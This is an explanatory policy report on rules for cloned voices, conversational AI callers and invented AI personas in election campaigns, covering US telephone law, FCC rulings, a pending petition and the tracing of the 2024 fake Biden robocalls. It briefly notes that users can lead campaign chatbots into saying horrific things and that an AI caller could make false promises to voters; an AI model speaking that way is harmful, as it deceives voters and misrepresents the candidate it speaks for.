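# Rules on synthetic voices and undisclosed AI personas in election campaigns

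## Cloned voices, AI callers and AI personas: what the rules are about

Election campaigns, and people who want to damage them, can use software to imitate a candidate's voice, hold phone or text conversations with voters, and post online as supporters who do not exist. Governments regulate these uses through a mixture of telephone law, election law, advertising rules and platform regulation, much of which predates the software. The United States, India, the European Union, South Korea, Brazil and Singapore have each taken a different approach, but in all of them someone has to decide whether a particular call, clip or account is lawful and, if it isn't, act before people vote.

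Campaigns in the United States now use these techniques routinely. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) reported more than 200 AI-made commercials in that autumn's congressional elections and no federal regulation of AI in politics as such. Federal telephone law does cover AI voices on calls to mobile phones. The same month, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voter data, according to Markovic (2026) in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*. In April, a group backing a liberal judge, Chris Taylor, had used an AI assistant to text about 1.1 million people before a state Supreme Court election, Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won, but the race was so lopsided that her win is very weak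 evidence of the assistant's effect.

### How software copies a voice

A synthetic voice is any speech that software produces, whether or not it resembles a real person. A voice clone is a synthetic voice that imitates a particular real person. Most current clones are made by "zero-shot" cloning, so called because the software needs no training on the person it imitates. Developers first train a text-to-speech model on other speakers. The user then supplies one recording of a speaker new to the model and any text, as *DS-TTS* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task. The model picks out the features that make the voice recognisable, such as its timbre, and generates the new words with those features. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), which used cloning to improve speech recognition for people with a speech disorder, reports that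 a few seconds of audio are enough.

Until recently, a voice clone tended to copy the delivery of the sample as well as the voice, so a flat recording produced flat speech even when the text called for anger. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) aims to take only the speaker's identity from the recording and let the text determine the delivery. Its extra round of training reduced the dependence on an expressive sample, and human listeners confirmed the difference. A dull clip of a politician at a committee hearing may therefore be enough to make a convincing furious speech. Candidates can hardly protect themselves by keeping recordings private, since they have to speak in public.

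Cloning a voice costs very little. Fortune (2024) reported that a political consultant paid a street magician $150 for the fake Joe Biden message sent to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. Albert Fox Cahn, a New York privacy campaigner, made a parody clone of his mayor's voice for $50 in about ten minutes, much of which he spent working out how to write the words in Klingon and Elvish, according to a New York Times article reproduced at length in *More AI shenanigans*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

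Companies that sell voice cloning could in principle check that the person being imitated has agreed. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular products lacked basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. With those four, NBC Miami explained, a user could upload someone's speech from TikTok or YouTube and tick a box claiming permission. A fifth company, Resemble AI, required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing an old recording from a computer. Only Descript made unauthorised cloning difficult, by requiring the speaker to read out a specific consent statement, though a clone from another service could read it instead.

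### Recordings, conversations and invented people

A robocall is an automatically placed phone call that plays a recorded or synthetic voice. Everyone hears the same message and no one can ask questions, so an investigator can use one voter's recording as good evidence of what the others heard.

A conversational AI caller is software that phones voters and talks with them in a synthetic voice. It transcribes what the voter says, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system speaks it. Daniels, an underdog congressional candidate, used an early example called "Ashley", made by the company Civox. The Nation (2024) reported that Ashley spoke more than 20 languages, and that Civox's chief executive expected its calls to rise from tens of thousands a day to six figures. Each conversation would be different, so a single recording no longer shows what a campaign has been telling voters.

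Campaigns also use AI to text voters. Convos, one of the firms selling the service, builds its chatbots from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. A Republican strategist told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a human usually writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies. This handover matters for any rule that depends on whether a person or an AI sent the message.

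An AI persona is an invented human identity whose messages AI writes or speaks. It may be a first name at the end of a text message, or a social media account with a photograph, a home town and opinions. Campaigns were paying people to run fake accounts long before AI removed most of the wage bill. In *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, a study for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, Calabrese and Müller mention paid troll accounts in Venezuela's 2024 election.

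### Three questions that "deepfake" runs together

In ordinary use, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that falsely appears authentic. Legal definitions differ, and much of the difference comes from mixing up three separate questions: whether the voice is synthetic, whether the person imitated agreed, and whether anyone told the audience.

The multilingual phone calls of Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, help show the difference between cloned voices, AI callers and AI personas. In October 2023 Adams said the city had begun sending robocalls in his own voice in many languages, including Mandarin and Yiddish, neither of which he speaks. The calls advertised things like city hiring events. The city used software from ElevenLabs, and the calls cost about $32,000 in all. These were government calls, but a campaign could make the same kind.

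Adams had enthusiastically agreed to have his voice imitated, but the calls did not tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. Another reporter asked whether listeners learned that he didn't speak Mandarin, and Adams said no. In the transcript, which New York City published as *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), he argued that people who phone a service want an answer and don't mind whether a machine gives it. He also said that many New Yorkers had been missing jobs down the block because they couldn't understand the robocalls they were getting, and that the translated calls had brought Bengali, Urdu and Spanish speakers to hiring halls.

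Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected to the calls. "The mayor is making deep fakes of himself," he told Izaguirre (2023), in *Eric Adams' revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin*. Several Language Log readers thought this absurd, since Adams had consented and they saw no difference between the calls and a mayor reading a phonetic translation off a card. Another reader saw no intent to deceive, because Adams had been open about the AI. He had been open with reporters, but the people who answered the phone were not told. Adams said, with some pleasure, that strangers kept stopping him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. Some listeners clearly came away with a false belief about him, and a reputation for speaking other languages is useful to a mayor in a city where more than 1.5 million people speak Spanish at home.

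A politician who consents to a voice clone still cannot check what it says in a language he doesn't speak. Eric Adams's AI messages in Yiddish were incoherent, according to Ynetnews' *New York Mayor Eric Adams sends incoherent Yiddish messages using AI*.

If these had been campaign calls, their legality would depend on the country. Brazil's electoral court bans synthetic audio or video that alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy, "even with authorization", as Calabrese and Müller quote the rule, so Adams's consent would not make the calls legal. Under a French criminal provision, either consent or disclosure would be enough. The EU's AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed to the audience, regardless of consent. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) that content counts as a deepfake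 if it resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

Four test cases make it easier to compare bodies of law.

| Test case | What happens | Synthetic voice? | Did the person imitated agree? | Does the audience know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile clone | Someone clones a candidate's voice without permission and phones voters telling them not to vote | Yes | No | No |
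| Authorised clone | A campaign clones its own candidate's voice, with permission, to phone voters in a language the candidate does not speak | Yes | Yes | Only if the campaign tells them |
| AI volunteer | A campaign's software phones or texts voters under a human name without saying it is a machine | On calls, yes; texts have no voice | The software imitates no real person | No |
| Invented supporters | A firm paid by a campaign runs social media accounts of people who do not exist, with AI-written posts | Usually no voice at all | The accounts imitate no real person | No, and it doesn't know who is paying either |

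A law against impersonation covers the hostile clone but not the AI volunteer or the invented supporters, because in those cases no one's voice was stolen. A law on artificial voices covers the AI volunteer's phone calls but not its texts.

### Five kinds of rule

Lawmakers have reached for five tools, often several at once.

The oldest subject of these rules is the consent of the person called, which people often confuse with the consent of the person imitated. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts automated and artificial-voice calls, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, ruled in 2024 that AI voices count as artificial. Calls to mobile phones that use these voices generally need prior express consent, meaning the voter agreed before the call. The rule works only if someone can identify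 the caller and ask for proof of consent, which is hard when the caller uses caller ID spoofing to show the voter a false number.

A label tells the audience that the voice or text comes from AI. For audio, the EU's code of practice calls for a spoken disclaimer at the start, since a listener can't see an icon. The AI Act divides the duties between the provider, which makes the AI system and must put a machine-readable mark in its output, and the deployer, the person or body that uses the system professionally and must tell the audience. Labels work only if they survive copying and editing and if speakers are willing to apply them, which people who phone voters with hostile voice clones won't be.

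A ban makes the content unlawful whether or not it is labeled. To work, it needs a definition that officials can apply within days and an offender they can punish. Brazil can remove an offending candidate from the ballot, a serious threat to campaigns but not to anonymous pranksters. Calabrese and Müller also report criticism that the Brazilian rules leave key terms undefined, including "disinformative content."

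Payer disclosure identifies who funded a message. It works only if a record connects the payer to the post and the platform or contractor keeps and shows that record. During Romania's 2024 presidential election, a TikTok campaign with opaque funding helped the ultra-nationalist Călin Georgescu win the first round, and the adverts lacked the political label that Romanian law required.

Removal-on-notice rules require a platform or party to take content down once someone reports it. In 2024 the Election Commission of India (ECI), which runs and polices the country's elections, told parties in a non-binding advisory to remove deepfakes within three hours. Such rules work only if someone spots the content and the host removes it quickly. They are nearly useless against phone calls, which are over by the time anyone complains.

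### Deception, speech and cheap outreach

The first argument for strict rules is that hostile voice clones can mislead voters. A false instruction about voting does its harm within hours, and a later correction can't restore the vote of someone who stayed home. A broader concern is whether people can trust callers. AARP, which represents older Americans, told the FCC that disclosure on AI calls would make people more alert to fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. Some people in the political texting business are also uneasy. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, told Javaid that users can lead chatbots into saying horrific things, and that this is worse when the chatbot is speaking as the candidate.

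The opposing argument is that political speech deserves more protection than most speech and currently gets less. The conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC in August 2026 to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without prior consent. Its president wanted these calls treated like those about "package deliveries, bank accounts, and doctor's appointments", as quoted in Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). I find this hard to dismiss out of hand, because it is odd for a pharmacy reminder to reach a voter more easily than a candidate does.

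The National Consumer Law Center objected that granting the request would mean more unwanted automated calls, and that misinformation and deepfakes of recognisable voices could spread just before the midterm elections (Rouzer, 2026, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*). In remarks quoted by Token Runner, Senator Chuck Schumer warned that campaigns could fake an opponent's voice telling a lie, and FCC commissioner Anna Gomez warned that the change would cause chaos so close to Election Day.

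The technology also appeals to small campaigns. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told Javaid that his product is "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and replies within 30 seconds in any language. Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,600 voters' questions and came fifth of 56. Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan gave speeches from prison through a clone of his own voice, which a total ban on clones would have prevented. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) objected that the FCC's proposed disclosure rules for AI calls would burden campaigns with extra costs.

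Cahn made his Klingon-speaking clone of Adams without permission and posted it with a parody tag. A rule based only on the consent of the person imitated would have banned this parody but allowed the mayor's own undisclosed calls. To accommodate such work, a 2023 US Senate bill against deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates exempted parody and satire, and the EU allows a more discreet label on evidently satirical work.

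Calabrese and Müller found little sign that the fake Biden call or other AI fabrications significantly changed how Americans voted in 2024, and campaigns mostly used AI for practical or creative purposes. But a call that keeps a few hundred people at home wrongs them even if it doesn't change the result, and the tools have become cheaper and better since 2024.

The outreach argument also has a weakness, because the technology is cheap for every campaign, not only for underdogs. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), Club for Growth's request covers all non-commercial political calls, not only those from candidates who can't afford a phone bank. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting used to work until campaigns overused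 it. Vendors say their clients prefer not to talk about their bots in public, partly because nobody knows how voters will react. If voters stop replying once they learn that a machine is texting them, a disclosure rule takes away much of what those campaigns are paying for.

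## Getting consent before an AI voice phones a voter: United States telephone law

No federal rule in the United States requires campaigns to tell voters that a machine is calling them. For many calls, though, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) requires the voter's consent before the campaign dials. Whether a call needs consent depends on the type of phone called and whether a person is speaking.

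Suppose a congressional campaign has the numbers of 7,000 cell phones, whose owners never agreed to automated calls, and 3,000 home landlines. It wants to call each number once in the two weeks before election day. It could use volunteers, a recording of the candidate or a conversational AI caller.

### Which phone rings, and who is speaking

Campaign volunteers can generally phone voters' mobiles without prior consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), found in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, makes it unlawful to call a mobile with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent or there is an emergency. A volunteer talking live uses neither kind of voice. The same provision restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, but the definition covers only equipment that can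 store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". In Facebook v. Duguid (2021), the Supreme Court read those words narrowly, so software that only works through a stored list doesn't qualify. Campaigns phone from voter lists, so the autodialer restriction seldom affects them.

The campaign would, however, need consent from all 7,000 mobile owners before playing them either a recording of the candidate or an AI voice.

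The statute also requires consent for calls to home landlines, but Congress let the FCC exempt calls that have no commercial purpose, and the FCC has done so since 1992. The current rule, *Delivery restrictions* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lets a campaign place up to three calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice to a home line in any 30-day period without prior consent. The TRACED Act, a 2019 law against robocalls, required the FCC to set a cap, and the FCC (2021) reasoned that three calls gave noncommercial callers several chances a month to get their message across.

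Under the exemption, the message must identify at the start who is responsible for the call and give a contact number during or after the message. Within two seconds of that identification, it must offer a key press or spoken command that adds the voter to the campaign's do-not-call list and ends the call. A message left on voicemail must include a toll-free number the voter can call to be added to the list. The campaign must have a written do-not-call policy and staff who know how to use it, act on each request within ten business days, and honour the request for five years.

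| Who or what speaks | Call to a mobile | Call to a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer, live | No prior consent, unless the campaign uses an autodialer | No prior consent |
| A recording of the candidate | Prior express consent | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days, with an opt-out |
| An AI voice, recorded or conversational | Prior express consent | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days, with an opt-out |

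Sorting numbers into the table's categories can be difficult because people can keep a landline number when they switch to a mobile. A caller who doesn't know about the switch is protected for the first 15 days, unless the number is on a do-not-call list. After that, the call counts as a call to a mobile. Some landlines also don't count as home lines. A campaign calling older voters could easily overlook that a phone in a patient's room in a hospital or elderly home has the same consent protection as a mobile, and that the noncommercial exemption doesn't apply to it.

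Consent is simpler for campaigns than for businesses. The FCC requires signed, written consent only for advertising and telemarketing, which it defines in terms of selling, renting or investing in property, goods or services. A call asking for a vote is neither, so spoken agreement is enough, although a campaign that can't prove the agreement would have a weak defense if someone sued.

Voters can withdraw consent, but the FCC has just let callers limit withdrawals. According to Gayed's *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (2026), since 25 November 2026 callers may treat an opt-out from one category of informational call as covering only that category, and may name a single method for opting out. The FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), defined an informational robocall as any that contains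 no advertisement or telemarketing, a definition that political calls fit. The FCC had bank alerts and appointment reminders in mind, but a campaign could now argue that a voter who opted out of its event invitations had not opted out of its turnout calls.

### Why the FCC counts an AI voice as artificial

The TCPA does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls from a fake Joe Biden, the FCC unanimously adopted a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC 24-17). It concluded that cloned and other AI-generated voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", whether or not they resemble anyone real. Callers therefore need the same consent for an AI voice as for a recording.

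The FCC refused to make an exception for technology that "purport[s] to provide the equivalent of a live agent", although a company might argue that software that listens and answers is closer to a live agent than to a recording. The FCC relied on its 2020 ruling about soundboards, systems in which a human operator stays on the line and chooses which recorded clip to play next. It had held that the operator's presence didn't turn a prerecorded call into a live one, and it applied the same reasoning to AI that interacts with the person called.

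The FCC later proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an AI voice to talk on the phone. They would need an exemption only if the TCPA already covered them, which suggests that the FCC thinks it applies even when a human chooses every word. The TCPA would presumably also cover a candidate speaking live through translation software.

The ruling applies only when the campaign places the call, so a voter who calls a campaign's hotline and reaches an AI has no TCPA claim.

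The FCC announced the ruling under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", which misstates the law. An analysis on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish commentary, pointed out that the ruling only confirmed that existing restrictions apply to AI voices. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC at the time, said in her own statement that the calls are illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". An AI-voiced political call is as lawful as a recorded one if the recipient agreed to receive it, or if it goes to a home landline within the three-call limit.

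AI-written text messages fall outside the ruling because they have no voice. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out soon after the ruling that it doesn't require consent for using AI to write text. In Trim v. Reward Zone (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a text message can't be a "prerecorded voice" because a voice is something people hear. The TCPA's consent rule therefore covers a campaign's texts only if the campaign sends them with an autodialer, and list-based texting software generally isn't one.

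Many texting systems have a person click "send" for each message so that the systems can't be called automatic. In May 2026, Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to declare such a system an autodialer when the person's only job is to click the button, thousands of times an hour. The FCC invited comments on the petition in September. If it agreed with Shields, much political texting would need prior consent, whether a human or an AI wrote the messages.

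### No duty to say that the caller is a machine

The FCC defended its ruling partly by arguing that consent would give people "the knowledge that they should be cautious" about AI calls. Consent can hardly do that under the current rules, because voters consent to artificial or prerecorded voices in general. Someone who once agreed to recorded reminders from a party has also agreed, under the FCC's rules, to calls from a conversational AI. The campaign must identify itself on the call but doesn't have to say that it is using AI.

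The FCC's August 2024 proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, would have required callers using an AI voice to disclose it clearly at the start of each call. Callers collecting consent would have had to warn people that it might cover AI-generated calls, and senders of autodialed texts would have had to give a similar warning about AI-written content. The FCC also asked whether a special tone or an on-screen icon would work better than words, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same caller.

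The FCC proposed to cover any call using a tool that generates a voice or text with "computational technology or other machine learning, including predictive algorithms". The AAPC, which represents political consultants, reasonably called this definition overly broad, since it could include crude text-to-speech that no listener would mistake for a person. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, supported both AI-specific consent and disclosure during the call, but only for calls it considered likely to deceive: interactive calls, where the voter may not know whether a human is talking, and calls that use a clone to misrepresent who is calling. This approach would exempt a plainly robotic polling-place reminder but cover both the AI volunteer and the hostile clone. The authorised clone would be arguable, since the candidate really is behind the call.

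The FCC took comments until October 2024 and had not adopted the proposal by the summer of 2026. The consent and identification rules in force on 20 July 2026, as reproduced in the eCFR, do not define an AI-generated call or require callers to disclose one.

### What a mistake costs

If the campaign with 10,000 numbers ignored the consent rule and had its AI caller phone everyone once, each person called unlawfully could sue under the U.S. Code for actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. The court could award up to three times as much if it found that the campaign broke the law willfully or knowingly.

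- At $500 a call, 7,000 unlawful calls come to $3.5 million.
- At $1,500 a call, they come to $10.5 million.
- The 3,000 landline calls add nothing, provided the campaign met the conditions of the exemption.

If the campaign can prove that 2,000 of the mobile owners had agreed, the range falls to between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. If it calls each of the original 7,000 three times, the range rises to between $10.5 million and $31.5 million. Few voters would sue alone for $500, but lawyers can combine their claims in a class action, so a legal department may worry more about the TCPA than about laws aimed at deepfakes.

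These damages apply whether or not the call deceives anyone, so an AI call that correctly tells a voter where the polling station is carries the same $500 as one that lies about the election date. The rule is therefore poorly targeted at deception, but it is easy to use in court, because the voter has to prove only that the voice was artificial and what type of phone was called. The campaign then has to prove consent.

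The FCC can also fine callers, with an additional penalty of up to $10,000 for an intentional violation. It must give notice of the charge within four years if the violation was intentional and within one year otherwise. Its best-known political case, which involved no AI, was against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative hoaxers behind recorded calls in 2020 that falsely warned people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them $5,134,000 under the TCPA.

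### Courts can now disagree with the FCC

Until 2025, many lower courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. A 1950 statute, the Hobbs Act, requires anyone directly challenging an FCC order to do so in an appeals court within 60 days, and those lower courts read it to bar district judges from questioning an order later in ordinary lawsuits.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson. The FCC had decided that the TCPA didn't cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge, believing that this decision bound him, had cut those recipients out of a class action over junk faxes. The Supreme Court held that district courts must interpret the statute for themselves, giving the agency's view appropriate respect. The dissenters argued that businesses could no longer be sure an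 unchallenged order would hold.

In Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2026, a customer sued a pest-control company over prerecorded calls about renewing his service. He had given the company his mobile number, but he argued that these were telemarketing calls and that the FCC's rules therefore required his written consent. The court held that spoken consent is enough because the statute requires "prior express consent" and doesn't mention writing. The written-consent rule is still in the federal regulations, but private plaintiffs in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states the Fifth Circuit covers, can no longer rely on it.

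Bradford has little direct effect on campaigns, because political calls never needed written consent. It matters more because FCC 24-17 is also the agency's reading of words that Congress left undefined. A campaign facing the $10.5 million claim could argue that a conversational AI doesn't use an "artificial voice" as Congress meant the term in 1991, and a district judge would now have to consider that argument afresh.

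The argument would probably fail, because a voice that no person is producing is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The closest judicial support is a line in Trim, cited in the FCC's ruling, which describes an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". It is weak authority, because Trim was about text messages and the judges didn't need to decide anything about AI voices. A caller might do slightly better with landlines, where the statute restricts using an artificial voice "to deliver a message". The caller could argue that a two-way conversation is more than delivering a message. The mobile provision doesn't contain those words.

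Congress could settle the matter. Figliola (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, lists a pending bill, the Creating Legal and Ethical AI Recordings Act, that would apply telephone standards to AI-generated messages by statute. Until this or a similar bill passes, callers and voters depend on an interpretation that any district court may reject.

The FCC's exemptions are easier to defend in court, because Congress expressly gave the agency power to exempt noncommercial calls to landlines and calls to mobiles that are free to the recipient. A court reviewing such an exemption would ask whether the FCC stayed within that power. So an FCC decision to loosen the consent rule for political calls could hold up better in court than its 2024 decision to apply that rule to AI voices.

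### Club for Growth's petition

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth petitioned the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices on mobiles without prior consent. Because the ban on such calls is in both the statute and the FCC's rules, the group had to ask for an exemption in addition to a waiver.

According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group offered to accept the landline conditions: three calls per caller in 30 days, an automated opt-out, a do-not-call list, and no charge to the voter. The group says it wants AI calling tools to reach more people, including in more languages, and that current rules chill political speech. AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the group also expects more accurate polling and more uniform rules, since unsolicited automated calls to landlines are already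 lawful.

The uniformity argument is the best of these. A campaign can make an AI call to a household's landline without liability, but the same call to a mobile in the same home exposes it to $500 in damages. The statute lists mobiles alongside services that charge people for incoming calls, a concern that has faded as phone plans have changed. However, people carry their mobiles everywhere, so an unwanted call to one is more intrusive than a call to a landline.

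The group's comparison with package deliveries and doctors' appointments looks weaker given the rules for those calls. A delivery company may notify only the person expecting the package, generally once, in about a minute, and without advertising. A healthcare provider may call only a number the patient supplied, and only for listed purposes such as appointment reminders. These callers all have some existing business with the person they phone, whereas a political group would be calling strangers.

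In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), the association persuaded the Supreme Court that the TCPA unconstitutionally favoured callers collecting government debts over political callers. The Court struck out the debt collectors' exception and left the ban on everyone else in place. A successful free-speech challenge to the better treatment of delivery firms could likewise end their exemption without giving candidates one.

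Opponents focused on the calls that the conditions would still allow. The cap applies to each caller, and Rouzer, for the National Consumer Law Center, called it meaningless because so many campaigns, political action committees and nonprofits could each use their own allowance. Twelve groups active in one Senate race could lawfully make 36 calls to the same voter in a month. Rouzer also objected that callers would have ten days to act on a request to stop. The landline rules allow up to ten business days, so a caller who received a request on 20 October 2026 and took the full time could lawfully have kept calling until election day, 3 November.

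Another critic, Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that an AI could make false promises about a candidate or mislead voters with incomplete information. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that voters might not know what the AI did with the data it collected, and that the change would weaken a major deterrent.

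Harper's point about deterrence is the strongest objection. Laws against voter intimidation and election deception would still apply, as AP noted, but enforcing them means examining what the caller said and often what the caller intended. At present, an AI call to the mobile of someone who never agreed to it is unlawful regardless of its content. If the FCC granted the petition, investigators could no longer rely on the lack of consent alone.

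Club for Growth says its calls aren't robocalls, presumably because its AI would converse rather than play a recording. But under the FCC's 2024 ruling, any call with an artificial voice is a robocall, and the group's petition for an exemption makes sense only if the TCPA covers AI voices.

The FCC closed the comment period on the petition on 19 October, fifteen days before the midterms. AP had reported that a decision could come by the end of October, but The Dispute Index still listed the petition as pending on 20 October, and no decision has emerged since. The consent rule was still in force during the midterms.

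### The four test cases under telephone law

| Test case | Mobile | Home landline | If the FCC granted the petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile clone | Unlawful without the voter's consent | Unlawful if the caller hides who is responsible or offers no opt-out | Mobiles would follow the landline rule |
| Authorised clone | Lawful only with the voter's consent | Lawful up to three times in 30 days | Lawful on mobiles up to three times in 30 days |
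| AI volunteer | Calls need the voter's consent; texts do not, unless an autodialer sends them | Lawful up to three times in 30 days | Calls lawful on mobiles up to three times in 30 days; no change for texts |
| Invented supporters | Outside telephone law | Outside telephone law | No change |

A candidate's permission to clone their own voice does not replace the consent of the people called. A campaign that copied Eric Adams's Mandarin-speaking voice clone would still need the agreement of each mobile owner it rang. On landlines it would need nobody's agreement and would not have to disclose that the candidate speaks no Mandarin.

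A caller using the landline exemption must give the names of "the individual caller" and the organisation, a rule the FCC wrote with humans in mind. An AI volunteer that introduces itself as Ashley has no individual to name, and the regulations don't settle whether an invented first name satisfies the requirement, breaches it or makes no difference. A campaign can reduce the risk by having the AI name the campaign first, which the rules require anyway.

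A hostile call in a cloned voice breaks the consent rule on mobiles in the same way as an honest recording, and the damages are the same. These calls don't need consent on landlines, so the offence there is failing to identify the caller. In theory, a hoaxer could phone landlines in a rival's cloned voice, give his own name and number at the start, offer an opt-out and tell people to stay at home without breaking the telephone rules discussed here. Dealing with him would be left to election law. Real hoaxers leave out their names, which breaches the identification rule on every kind of phone, but voters can't sue a caller they can't identify.

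## Tracing a fake call and collecting the penalty: the New Hampshire case

Voters seldom learn who is behind a hostile voice clone, but investigators can sometimes find out quickly. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters heard a fake Joe Biden voice in phone calls. Seventeen days later, the FCC had a document naming Steve Kramer, the political consultant who ordered the calls. The FCC fined him, the state prosecuted him, and a group of voters sued him. Nearly two years after the calls, he was still refusing to pay anyone.

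### Kramer's three days of preparation

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes Kramer's preparations, drawing on his emails, company records and an interview he gave investigators. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to a street magician who was familiar with AI tools. The magician ran it through voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 over Venmo.

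Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because it is a Biden catchphrase and gets people's attention. In the recording, the fake Biden accused Republicans of pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary and said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Anyone who votes in a primary can vote again in November.

Kramer also needed a phone number to show on voters' screens. He wanted one with New Hampshire's area code, because people there are more likely to answer it, and searched federal campaign finance filings. He chose the number of the treasurer of a group that was urging Democrats to write in Biden, who wasn't on the ballot. The FCC withheld her name, but Fortune identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a last line, not in Biden's voice,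 inviting voters to phone the same number if they wanted no more calls.

He asked for the calls to start at 6:15 pm on Sunday 21 January. At about 6:17, a man called Sullivan to ask about the political call he had just received from her number. By 7:12, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of Life Corp., a company under the same ownership. By about 8 pm, ten more strangers had called Sullivan. She spent that night and all of Monday trying to correct the message for as many people as she could.

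### Following the call from company to company

Kramer wrongly assured the magician that nobody could trace the call because he had spoofed the number. Spoofing changes the number the voter sees, but each phone company still has its own record of which company handed it the call.

Traceback uses those records. The company that delivered the call to the voter looks up which company passed it the call. That company does the same, and so on back to the originating provider, which first put the call on the public network and can name the customer who sent it. In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium run by the trade association USTelecom, does this work under a 2019 law.

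By 31 January the group had told the FCC that Lingo Telecom, a Michigan company, was the originating provider for many of the Biden calls. Lingo named Life Corp. as its customer. On 7 February, in response to an FCC subpoena, Life said that Voice Broadcasting had used its services and that Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. So there were three companies between Kramer and the public network, and the investigators needed legal powers as well as call records to trace the calls to him.

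On 6 February, before a full investigation, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating unlawful robocalls. It also told every other US provider that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo hadn't dealt with the problem within 48 hours. If every provider had done so, Lingo would have had no business left, so this was probably a more frightening prospect than a fine. The state attorney general sent Life Corp. a cease-and-desist order the same day.

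The primary was on 23 January, eight days before the traceback group answered, so the tracing came too late to help anyone who had stayed at home. Kramer said nothing in public until 26 February, three days after the magician had told NBC News about the job. The audio-security company Pindrop had meanwhile worked out from the sound of the recording that ElevenLabs software had produced it, but this did not identify who had used the software.

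### How Lingo vouched for a number it had never checked

Phone companies have a safeguard, called STIR/SHAKEN after two sets of technical standards, that works while a call is in progress. Federal rules have required most providers to use it on their internet-based networks since June 2021. The originating provider gives each call an encrypted signature and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The receiving provider checks the signature and uses the grade, together with other information, to decide whether to connect the call, block it or flag it as suspicious.

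There are three grades, as the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo explains:

- **A:** the provider put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer has a connection to the number shown.
- **B:** the provider put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the number.
- **C:** the provider has no relationship with whoever made the call. This is typical of calls arriving from abroad.

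The encryption proves which provider gave the grade and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the provider was trustworthy.

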